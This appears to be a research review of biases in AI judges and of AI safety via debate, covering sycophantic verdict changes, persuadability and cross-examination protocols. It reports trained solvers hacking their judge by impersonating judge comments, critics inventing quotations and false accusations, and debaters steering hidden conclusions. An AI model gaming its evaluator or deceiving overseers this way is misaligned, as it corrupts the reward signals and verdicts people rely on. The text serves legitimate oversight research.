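The results for citations have reversed. Ye and colleagues added invented books, web addresses and quotations to the worse answer. They reported that judges openly favoured answers with references. The later study found that most citations in the published data belonged to other answers, apparently because of a mix-up, so it generated new ones and also tested them on the better answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo still favoured the answer with a citation, but all five judges from 2026 marked it down.

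GPT-6.1 Sol chose the better answer 59 per cent of the time without citations, 94 per cent when the worse answer had a fake citation and 27 per cent when the better one did. A benchmark that put fake citations only on worse answers would therefore overstate this judge's accuracy. Some of the citations were absurd (one quoted Nelson Mandela confirming that the last step in a bird's development is to leave the nest), so distrusting answers that included them may be reasonable. Researchers would have to use real citations to find out whether these judges are biased against citations in general.

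### Objections after the verdict

A judge in a conversation may have to defend its verdict. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) compared this situation with ordinary judging, using multiple-choice questions on which two models gave different answers. In one arrangement, the first model saw the second's full reasoning as a follow-up from the user and had to choose a final answer. In the other, it saw both answers side by side in a new prompt and had to pick the more accurate one. The researchers aimed to include equal numbers of questions the first model had got right and wrong.

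The table shows how often, in per cent, each model chose the opposing answer.

| Model | Follow-up | Side by side | Follow-up, first answer right | Side by side, first answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.5 | 31.7 | 27.5 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2 | 26.5 | 23.5 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 16.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6 | 66.1 | 66.5 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6 | 46.1 | 26.8 | 35.7 |
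| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0 | 56.5 | 80.3 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1 | 40.6 | 49.6 | 25.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9 | 53.4 | 66.7 | 35.5 |

Seven of the eight models chose the opposing answer more often in the follow-up than when the two answers were presented side by side. The average across all eight was 56 per cent in the follow-up and 44 per cent side by side. GPT-4o mini chose it less often in the follow-up, and the difference for DeepSeek V3 was too small to rule out chance. Llama 3.3 70B gave up four in five of its correct answers in the follow-up, nearly twice as many as side by side.

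But many of these changes were corrections. With half of the first answers right, the average rates would leave about 61 per cent of final answers correct after a follow-up and 62 per cent side by side. The gap would be much larger for a judge that is usually right. If nine in ten first answers had been correct and the models had switched at the same rates, the figures would be about 56 per cent after a follow-up and 68 per cent side by side.

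The reply that changed the most answers gave no reasons. When the user wrote only "The answer should be C", models adopted the user's answer 84.5 per cent of the time on average. They did so even in three-quarters of the cases where they had been right. A more formal request to assess the answer C, also without reasons, succeeded only 24 per cent of the time. A model may have taken the blunt version as an instruction or a correction from an answer key, but a judge that accepts it does so without new evidence about the question.

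*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by Meta researchers, applied similar pressure to nine models on judging tasks such as classifying texts as safe or toxic. After the first verdict, a scripted user expressed doubt, gave a counterargument, claimed that an expert disagreed, or claimed that three independent reviewers did. Citing the invented reviewers was the most effective tactic at first, changing about 27 per cent of verdicts in one turn, compared with about 20 per cent for each of the others.

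The models differed widely. On average across the four kinds of pressure, GPT-5 changed 32 per cent of its verdicts after one challenge and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 was the steadiest when the researchers repeated the prompt or made trivial changes to it, changing 2 per cent of its verdicts, but it changed 44 per cent under sustained pressure. Repeating a prompt is therefore a poor test of whether a judge will keep its verdicts when challenged.

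The invented reviewers in the Meta study swayed judges far more than the invented majorities swayed the newest judges in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* However, the two studies used different models, and the Meta researchers deliberately chose items on which judges were likely to be unsure. Having reviewers contradict a judge's verdict may also sway the judge more than mentioning popular opinion in the original prompt.

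When a judge in the Meta study changed its verdict, it was far more likely to abandon a correct one than to fix a mistake. This is partly because the user always opposed the first verdict. If a judge is right 80 per cent of the time and changes verdicts at random, four in five changes will be for the worse. Kim and Khashabi's models started with only about half their answers right, which helps explain why objections somewhat improved their accuracy.

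### Talking to the person concerned

A judge may be more lenient when it addresses the person it is judging. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models first commented on the behaviour of an unnamed narrator, then received the same post as a message from the user.

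One poster had served on a jury, recognised the defendant as someone who had been a jerk at college, told nobody and pushed for a conviction. A model called this highly unethical and potentially illegal when judging the narrator, but only suggested that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial when replying to the user.

Across the 200 posts, the models withheld between 28 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46 per cent (Llama 3.3 70B) of their critical judgments when they replied to the user. Changes in the other direction were rare. A note that the user had recently felt lonely increased the share of withheld criticism by a further 13 points on average, a note about distress increased it by 10, and even a note about joy increased it by 8.

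The models were explicitly told to evaluate the narrator in one case but not when they replied to the user. Some of the missing criticism may therefore reflect a different task, since a person who posts a story to a chatbot may want comfort more than a verdict. The harsher judgment is also not always right. Claude found fault with the narrator in 94 per cent of posts and Qwen in only 58 per cent. The safest conclusion is that a chatbot's reply to a user is a poor substitute for its verdict on the same material. Developers who want a verdict should ask for one and present the material as someone else's.

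### When context is evidence

An LLM judge can become less accurate by ignoring a competent earlier grader's score. Suppose an earlier grader marks answers as correct or incorrect and is right 80 per cent of the time, the judge is right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 answers, they will on average both grade 56 correctly and 6 incorrectly. They will disagree on the other 38, and the earlier grader will be right on 24 of those. The judge would therefore grade 80 answers correctly if it always deferred to the earlier grader, compared with 70 if it ignored the earlier verdicts.

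But a judge that always defers to the earlier verdicts is useless as a second opinion. If the judge grades without seeing them, the two sets of verdicts will match on 62 answers, about 90 per cent of those matching verdicts will be correct, and the developer will know to check the other 38 answers. If the judge copies the earlier verdicts, those disagreements disappear. An earlier verdict can therefore be useful evidence when the judge has to produce the best single answer, but a leading suggestion when it has to check the earlier grader.

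Other people's judgments can help for the same reason. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), LLM judges decided whether an AI agent's response leaked private information or omitted something it should have shared. The judges agreed more with each other when they saw how human annotators had assessed responses to the same prompt. On 30 items, they also came closer to labels the researchers had carefully assigned. Privacy depends heavily on what people consider appropriate, so the annotations gave the judges information they could not have worked out from the response alone.

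Developers sometimes anchor a judge on purpose. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes showing the judge another response from the same category and its score, so that the judge uses the scale more consistently. The score is for a different response, so it does not reveal what verdict to give. A developer could still slant the results by choosing an unusually bad example that made everything else look good.

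A reason is generally safer than a bare verdict such as "2 out of 5", because the judge can check a claim like "The date in the second paragraph is wrong" against the text. Kim and Khashabi found some sign that models weigh reasons. Another model rated the arguments, and on average it rated objections that changed a model's answer slightly higher than the model's original reasoning, and objections that failed lower. But reasons can be selective. A list of an answer's three worst sentences may be accurate and still lead the judge if it leaves out everything the answer got right.

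To weigh a bare score, the judge needs information about who gave it, how accurate that grader usually is and whether the score applies to the current text. The prompts in the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues did not identify the grader or describe its accuracy, and the earlier score appeared to belong to a previous draft. Random scores can show whether a judge reacts to an earlier score, but not whether it reacts by the right amount. A better test would give the judge both correct and wrong scores from graders of known accuracy, and state that accuracy in the prompt. A judge that weighs evidence properly should rely more on the better graders and be more accurate with their scores than without them.

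## How debaters lead the judge

A debater in training earns the same reward for a verdict no matter how it persuaded the judge. In the mathematics debates that Kenton and colleagues ran in 2026, a solver writes a solution and a critic responds. The solver's reward is *r*, the share of the AI judge's eight votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − *r*. Suppose the solution is correct and the solver gets six votes, so the critic's reward is 0.25. If the critic wins two more votes by sounding more confident, its reward rises to 0.5, just as it would if it had won them by finding a real mistake. Because the solution is correct, the critic can increase its reward only by misleading the judge.

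Telling the critic to be honest doesn't remove this incentive. The usual prompt in these debates called the critic an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. Early in training the critic often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. Critics prompted instead to give the strongest evidence against the solution ended up behaving the same way.

Models may also tailor their case to the judge without being trained to debate. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first recorded which side four models favoured on moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion. They then described to each model a judge who would probably disagree with it, and let it choose which side to defend. The models tended to choose the side the judge was likely to favour.

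Supporters of debate expect the opposing debater to expose such tactics. Researchers have tested whether persuasive style sways a judge who hears both sides, but have paid less attention to the leading questions a debater might include in its speeches.

### Human judges and detective stories

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about four detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent person whom readers of the story had often suspected. Each debater described the scene, made its accusation and then gave a rebuttal. Participants judged one debate each and earned a small bonus if they named the culprit.

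Each story had one plain debate and 16 altered ones, which makes 68 in all. An altered debate changed one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways: it gave early information extra weight, made the speeches longer, used technical-sounding language or included flawed reasoning. Half of the altered debates helped the culprit's accuser and half helped the opponent, so Liu and colleagues could separate the effect of style from the effect of being right. If A and B are the two sides, they measured the shift as

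shift = ½ × [P(A wins when A's speeches are altered) − P(A wins when B's speeches are altered)]

The shift was 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the altered speeches, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. That side would therefore win about 59 per cent of the time in an otherwise even debate.

The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was individually statistically significant. The study therefore provides evidence that persuasive style matters, but little evidence about which style matters most. One of the fallacies it used, begging the question, resembles a leading question because it takes the disputed point for granted, but the results do not isolate that fallacy's effect.

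Liu and colleagues first screened each altered debate with six language models. They kept it only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. Because of this selection, the 8.6 points probably overstate the effect of these styles in a typical debate. However, training also selects for whatever moves the judge, so a trained debater might produce speeches more like the selected ones.

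Two other features of the design make the result harder to apply to debate. The researchers altered one side's speeches but left the opponent's unchanged, so the opponent could not object to the new wording as a live opponent might have. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so part of their effect may have come from that reason.

Some evidence suggests that objecting would help. The 88 participants who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the others. But participants answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, and people who have just rejected a side may be more likely to call it biased. Only 30 per cent of those who read an altered debate identified the right side, so a judge may need the opponent to point out the bias.

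### AI judges and divided courts

The most detailed evidence on AI judges comes from law. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. An AI judge then decided each case based on one randomly chosen argument for each side, always from two different advocates.

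Each advocate argued both sides of the same cases. If the arguments made no difference, every advocate should therefore win about half the time. For two advocates that win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of their *n* contests, Suttle and Lillis define the judge's persuadability as

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

The value p is how far the winner's success rate lies above one half, so if one advocate wins 75 contests out of 100, p is 0.25. Across the 20 judge set-ups, the average results imply that the stronger advocate won between 58 and 71 per cent of contests. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and just over 90 per cent.

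The lower figures partly reflect chance, because the formula counts whichever advocate won more often as the stronger one. With about 100 contests per pair, as here, a judge that ignored the arguments would appear to favour the "stronger" advocate about 54 per cent of the time, rather than 50 per cent. All 20 set-ups still showed a statistically significant effect.

The table gives results for five of the judges as percentages. The last two columns come from follow-up tests. In one, the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, the judge first decided the case without any arguments and then, in a new prompt, read only an argument for the opposite result.

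| Judge | Stronger advocate wins, all pairs | Strongest beats weakest | Verdict changes when order is reversed | Verdict changes after one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more thinking | 60 | 73 | 18 | 11 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61 | 72 | 17 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 69 | 90 | 16 | 76 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 70 | 82 | 26 | 93 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59 | 63 | 58 | 82 |

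GPT-5-nano is the hardest of these judges to persuade by the first two columns, but it changed most of its verdicts when the order changed, and it usually accepted a one-sided argument. Suttle and Lillis conclude that judges like this one have trouble telling strong arguments from weak ones, so two competing arguments nearly cancel out. A developer who looked only at the win rates could mistake this confusion for independent judgment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, by contrast, usually kept their verdicts when they read only the other side's case, which suggests that they had formed their own view.

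The one-sided test resembles consultancy, and its results depend on how the argument is presented to the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 11 per cent of its verdicts when the argument came in a new prompt, but 55 per cent when it came as a user's reply to the model's earlier decision. Kim and Khashabi found a similar difference for most of the models they tested. GPT-5.1, however, changed slightly fewer verdicts when the argument came as a reply (11 per cent) than when it came in a new prompt (17 per cent).

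AI judges might also lead one another. In *ChatEval*, several models discuss a judgment before making it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) offers possible explanations for why such discussion can make verdicts less reliable. A forceful speaker may win over the others with a poor argument, or a point made early and often may frame the whole discussion. The paper supports these explanations with selected cases, which do not show how often either problem occurs.

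### When a judge should be persuaded

A judge gains nothing from a debate if arguments cannot change its mind, so Suttle and Lillis do not treat persuadability as a fault in itself, and say there is no correct amount of it. They deliberately chose cases on which competent judges had disagreed, so nobody can say which AI verdicts were wrong, or whether the stronger advocates led the AI judges towards worse decisions.

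Where there is a right answer, the value of a persuadable judge depends on how often the truthful side argues better. Suppose a judge knows nothing about the subject and sides with the stronger argument with probability *p*. If the truthful side has the stronger argument in a share *q* of cases, then

accuracy = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

Suppose the correct side has the stronger argument in 70 per cent of cases (*q*). Raising the share of cases in which the judge follows the stronger argument (*p*) from 70 to 90 per cent then raises accuracy from 58 to 66 per cent. If *q* is 50 per cent, accuracy stays at 50 per cent whatever the value of *p*. If *q* is 30 per cent, so that the false side usually has the stronger argument, a judge with a *p* of 90 per cent is right in 34 per cent of cases.

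Some evidence suggests that sincerity gives a debater an advantage. The models that Carro and colleagues tested in 2025 were more persuasive when they defended the side they had favoured beforehand. These were questions of opinion, so the result doesn't show that debaters are more persuasive when they are right. However, when another model compared the arguments directly, it rated those that went against the debater's own view as higher in quality.

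*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) provides more direct support, since judges became more accurate when the debaters had trained to win against copies of themselves. Earlier attempts to train debaters had not produced a significant gain. In the 2024 study, debaters argued for assigned answers to two-option questions, so the result may not extend to debaters that write their own solutions.

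Suttle and Lillis tested whether legal content makes an argument stronger by having two copies of the same advocate argue against each other and giving only one of them the arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight match-ups, taking between 51 and 68 per cent of the contests. The content therefore helped somewhat, but only one of the eight results was statistically significant. Giving the real arguments to every advocate did little to close the gap between strong and weak advocates, so some of the strong advocates' advantage probably came from presentation or from how they used the material.

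Two law graduates compared pairs of arguments for the same side and picked the one more likely to persuade a court. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did. Neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although it was consistently the least successful with the AI judges. The AI judges may have been responding to features that lawyers would not value. But the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their ratings are an unreliable standard for which arguments deserved to win.

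A judge that is open to persuasion may not learn from its mistakes. In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate made human judges more accurate than they had been beforehand, but in most settings it did not improve weaker AI judges comparably.

### Speaking order

When debaters take turns, the second can answer the first debater's latest point, but nobody answers the second debater's last one. Carro and colleagues compared this format with simultaneous debate, in which both sides write each round's speech without seeing the other's, and found that taking turns gave the second debater a significant advantage. They therefore used simultaneous speeches in their 2026 experiment, and also swapped the order in which the judge saw them.

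Human judges seemed to favour the first speaker in the detective debates. They chose the first speaker's suspect 63 per cent of the time when that suspect was guilty and 59 per cent of the time when the suspect was innocent. However, Liu and colleagues kept the same speaking order within each story, so they were comparing two stories with two others, and the first speakers may have had easier cases.

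AI judges differ in which position they favour. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties in contests between their strongest and weakest advocates, 11 to 58 per cent of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. Three of the 20 set-ups reliably favoured the party they read about first, and five favoured the second.

Some of these changes are due to chance. Without any arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual verdict 97 per cent of the time. Two runs should therefore disagree at most about 6 per cent of the time (2 × 0.97 × 0.03), so order probably explains much of the 18 per cent in the table. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual verdict 92 per cent of the time, so two runs could disagree up to 15 per cent of the time by chance. It changed only 11 per cent of its verdicts when the order was reversed, so chance could account for all of those changes.

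A developer can show the judge the speeches in both orders if the debaters wrote them independently. In a debate with turns, swapping the finished speeches would put replies before the points they answer, so the developer would have to run a second debate in which the other side speaks first.

### Learning to exploit the judge

A model can learn to hack a judge without an opponent or clever rhetoric. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two very small models on mathematics problems, using an AI judge's approval as the reward. With one mid-sized judge, approval of the smaller model's answers to new problems rose from 57 to 91 per cent, while their accuracy fell from 33 to 25 per cent. With the smallest judge that Wang paired with this model, approval reached 100 per cent and accuracy fell to 2 per cent.

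The judges sometimes accepted simple mistakes. In one answer, every step was correct until the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31, and a relatively strong judge still accepted it. Judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones were generally fooled less by the end. The smaller model also made no clear progress when Wang rewarded it for correct answers, so the judges do not fully explain its failure to improve. But rewarding correct answers did not cause the collapse in accuracy that the weaker judges caused.

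Kenton and colleagues looked for the same problem in a much more capable model, and tested whether a critic would prevent it. Their judge was a weaker model that did not change during training. They measured how well its verdicts matched the truth with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

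TP and FP count the correct and incorrect solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN count the incorrect and correct solutions that it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 60 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.52. If the solver then learns to write more convincingly without getting more solutions right, the judge might accept 68 of the correct solutions and 25 of the wrong ones. The solver's average reward would rise from 0.70 to 0.93, while the MCC would fall to 0.25.

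When the solver trained without a critic, its reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and its accuracy peaked and then declined. The solver began to use authoritative language and to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained such impersonation. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

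With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and the solver's accuracy did not collapse. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, 4.7 points above training without the critic, and the critic recovered about 45 per cent of that gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two-point gain. On tasks without an answer key, a developer would not know when accuracy had peaked, and so would not know when to stop training.

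The comparison was somewhat uneven. To keep training stable, the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Judge hacking might therefore have appeared later partly because the solver learned more slowly, but slower learning does not obviously explain the higher peak.

### Word limits and exploitative critics

These results depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost all problems, because the judge favoured long responses. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over, prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think a debater exploiting the judge is "probably the default result" unless developers restrict the players.

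A word limit can hinder an honest critic, who may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error to a weak judge. The limit also didn't stop the critic from learning to complain about trivial ambiguities in the wording of problems, although this rarely won it a majority of votes. With the 150-word limit, it became more aggressive and used more emphatic formatting. Developers could also screen critiques before the judge reads them, but the screener might have weaknesses of its own.

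The critic behaved worse when the judge was less able to check its claims. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Giving the solver a rebuttal brought its accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, the rebuttal brought no advantage. The solver also used its rebuttal with the weakened judge to make accusations in emphatic language.

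Part of the difficulty is that knowing the truth does not make a critic persuasive. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train a critic in two ways. When trained to tell right solutions from wrong ones, it learned to do so reasonably well. When rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly, possibly because the judge was too inconsistent or too reluctant to change its mind.

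Kenton and colleagues describe a less encouraging experiment from about the same time, in which another team also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and judge hacking got worse during training. That team's starting model could already solve most of the problems, and the team limited how much it could reason. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, and updated the whole model during training. Any of these differences could have affected the results, but comparing the two experiments cannot show which one did.

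Both experiments show that a solver can improve while the judge is being misled. When Kenton and colleagues told the critic to mislead their weakened judge, it kept inventing errors throughout training, yet the solver's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. Correct solutions may still give the solver its best chance of winning, even if the judge wrongly rejects many of them. That may be good enough for a developer who wants only a better solver, but it doesn't help one who needs to rely on the verdicts or wants the critic to become honest too.

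It is also unclear whether the critic needs training at all. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate, imitated training by generating many solutions to a problem and selecting those that the judge scored highly. If there are *N* solutions, ranked from worst to best by score, and the procedure keeps the best of *n* random draws, then

P(solution with rank k is selected) = (k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

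With 50 possible solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2 per cent chance of being picked in one draw and an 18 per cent chance in ten. On programming problems, selecting more strongly for solutions the judge favours raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reduced the problem. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. Selecting the most effective critiques made almost no difference to accuracy, which suggests that an untrained critic might be enough.

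Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion based on preliminary runs, in which critics that did not learn alongside the solver gave results similar to or worse than using no critic. A solver in full training has time to learn what a fixed critic misses, whereas Arcadia Alignment could only choose among solutions the model already produced. Arcadia Alignment's main results also come from 28 questions and a judge that answered without reasoning.

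Even an untrained critic can mislead a judge that accepts its claims without checking them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairings of a stronger debating model with a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. In three pairings, adding a critic lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge and brought no benefit. Those judges also checked the solution much less often after a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the disagreement instead of testing it.

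## Questions put to debaters: cross-examination and overseer bias

Courts ordinarily let lawyers ask the other side's witnesses leading questions, which can also be useful in a debate between AI systems. A debater asked "What do you mean by that?" can reply at length without committing itself to a claim. A leading question such as "You mean the ice and the air trapped inside it, don't you?" puts one exact claim to the debater, and its opponent can use either a yes or a no. A debater also has reason to resist a suggestion that would hurt its case.

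### The ambiguity problem

In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues proposed a cross-examination rule after running debates at OpenAI in which people stood in for AI debaters. The questions were short physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time within ten minutes. In free-form debates, even motivated judges who spent about an hour could not reliably pick the right answer.

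One reason was that dishonest debaters dodged questions. When one was asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied, the debater asked what "varying" meant and then asked the honest side a new question. Barnes and colleagues responded by making the debaters narrow the dispute, round by round, to a single claim for the judge to decide. But a dishonest debater could still change what the claim meant.

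A debater can argue for Y by claiming that X is true and that X implies Y. If X is ambiguous, it may be true in one sense but imply Y only in another sense, in which it is false. In one of the physics debates, a debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "its displacement increases", so water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the total displaced water need not. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The debater could use whichever meaning the opponent was not attacking at the time.

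The judge can't simply penalise ambiguity. Each side had 250 characters for an argument, so honest debaters were bound to write ambiguous things too.

### Questioning an earlier copy

Under the rule that Barnes and colleagues devised, a debater may cross-examine its opponent instead of making an argument:

1. The debater picks something the opponent wrote earlier and asks a question about it in at most 200 characters.
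2. A copy of the opponent, as it was immediately after writing that text, answers in at most 200 characters. The copy has not seen anything that came later.
3. The debater may repeat the question, perhaps ten times, and choose which answer to show the judge.

Copying a language model in this way is easy. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that a researcher only has to remove the later messages from the model's context. For human debaters, Barnes and colleagues suggested either replaying the debate from the disputed point or using teams of two, in which a partner who has seen only the earlier part also answers. They had not tested the team version.

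Their example about prime numbers shows how the rule works. The honest debater says there are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), and the dishonest one says there are five. The dishonest debater might argue that there are three primes up to 5 and two more "between 5 and 10". The second claim is true only if "between" includes 5, but then the debater has counted 5 twice.

The honest debater asks an earlier copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs <, > and =. The copy answers that the phrase means greater than 5 and no greater than 10. Because 7 is the only prime in that range, the second claim is false and the honest debater can attack it. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead. The copy has to choose a definition without knowing which attack it will help.

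Repeating the question exposes a debater that has no fixed definition. If its copies are equally likely to give either of two definitions, there is a 99.8 per cent chance that ten attempts will produce both. The honest debater can then show the judge the answer that contradicts the opponent's current position. However, a dishonest questioner can also choose which answer to show. If an honest debater misdescribes its own claim 5 per cent of the time, there is a 40 per cent chance that it will do so at least once in ten attempts. That slip could count heavily against it, because the rules tell the judge to assume that one side never lies or misleads.

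The method requires a precise question and a copy that cannot see the later argument. The question does not have to be leading, and the one about primes is not. A leading question can be just as precise, but an agreeable model might say yes to both "You include 5, don't you?" and "You exclude 5, don't you?" A commenter on Barnes and colleagues' write-up suggested randomly reversing yes-or-no questions, so that a debater that always says yes would contradict itself. Researchers later used the same check to measure inconsistency in LLM judges.

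Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several debates, but did not report judges' accuracy with and without it. They also worried that a sufficiently evasive debater might defeat it, and that training might be unstable. A dishonest debater benefits when its opponent can't predict what it will say, but its copies must agree with one another, and the opponent may be a copy of the same model.

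An honest debater may also not know where to direct its questions. In one debate about water squirting from two pipes, the researcher playing both sides was fairly sure that an argument from Bernoulli's principle was wrong, because its conclusion would allow a perpetual motion machine, but she could not find the faulty step. A dishonest debater could exploit this by making an argument so long or confusing that neither side can find the flaw.

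*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer for arguments that do not depend too heavily on any one piece of evidence. Suppose the debaters agree to accept a claim if most published papers support it, and one debater says that two-thirds do. If most papers do not support it, at least a sixth of all the papers must be mislabelled. An opponent who picks at random from the papers said to support the claim therefore has at least a one in four chance of finding a mislabelled one. If the debater instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn the result, and the opponent can win by pointing this out.

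The chance of finding an error shrinks as the debate goes deeper. If the opponent has a one in four chance of finding the error at each of three levels, it has only a one in 64 chance of finding it at all three, so the debate has to run many times.

### Checking only the disputed step

Theorists have turned cross-examination into a way to check long computations by reading only a small part of them. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study a version in *Debate is efficient with your time* in which one debater writes down the result of every step, the other points to one that is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. For a computation with *m* elementary operations, the verifier needs to read at most log₂(*m*) + 3 bits. With about a million operations, that is 23 bits: 20 to locate the disputed operation and three for its output and two inputs.

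Most arguments also rely on human judgments, which vary from person to person. The 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras therefore has the first debater state probabilities. In their example, an AI system reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes one study as flawed and estimates a ¾ probability that a person would agree. If the other debater challenges this, human raters judge only whether that study is flawed. The first debater wins if the share who say yes is close enough to ¾, and loses otherwise.

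Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse this protocol. The first debater claims that a procedure, such as the caffeine review, would return "yes" with probability at least ⅔. At each step *t*, it states a probability *p̂ₜ* that the result is 1 rather than 0, given the earlier results. Copies of the two debaters each supply a random number, and the protocol combines the numbers to draw a result with that probability, so neither side can choose the result alone. The second debater either accepts the stated probability or challenges it.

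A challenge ends the debate. The verifier samples judgments on the disputed step and rejects the first debater's claim if

|*p̂*(sample) − *p̂ₜ*| ≥ 1/(4*d*), where *d* = 150*K*, rounded up.

If nobody challenges a step, the result of the last step decides the debate. *K* limits how much errors in individual judgments can affect the final answer. If the probability of every judgment changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of a final "yes" changes by at most *K* points.

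Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in 2023 that an honest debater defending a true claim wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever its opponent does. A debater defending a false claim wins with probability at most 2/5 against an honest challenger. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap. The number of human judgments needed depends on *K* but not on the length of the argument.

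The proof assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately and that people could have checked the whole argument given enough time. It also treats those judgments as the standard of correctness, so a mistake that most raters share would count as correct. The number of judgments needed does not grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. With *K* = 1, the published formula requires about 20 million judgments on the one disputed step. The theorem therefore helps explain how the required work grows, but it is not a practical procedure.

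### What a correct verdict leaves open

A debater can choose what else the judge learns, even if the judge reaches the right verdict and every statement is accurate enough to survive a challenge. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater who also wants to blame neglected maintenance can prove the bridge unsafe with evidence that subtly points to maintenance failures. The opponent may have nothing false to challenge, and nobody has asked the judge to decide who is to blame.

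To measure this freedom, Holland and colleagues imagine a debater that shifts every probability by a small amount Δ, up or down depending on a hidden fact. They prove that if Δ is below 1/(16*d*) and both sides make good estimates, the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the procedure would return "yes". The transcript also reveals information about the hidden fact, in an amount that grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps until it reaches a ceiling. This second result assumes that the probability at every step lies between 1 and 99 per cent and that the hidden fact is uncertain beforehand.

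The theorem measures how much the transcript reveals, whether or not the judge notices, so it doesn't show that people would be misled. The leak may also be very slow. With *K* = 1, the shift has to be smaller than 1 in 2,400, so the guaranteed leak would become large only after millions of steps, up to a constant that the theorem does not specify. The proof is best understood as showing that a guarantee of correct verdicts does not rule out this kind of steering.

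Holland and colleagues propose letting the challenger object to a pattern as well as to a single step. The verifier would average the debater's errors over the last *N* steps, so that chance errors tend to cancel while a consistent slant remains. A debater defending a true claim without a slant would still win with probability at least 3/5, but one with a slant of at least 1/(*d*√*N*) would win with probability at most 1/150.

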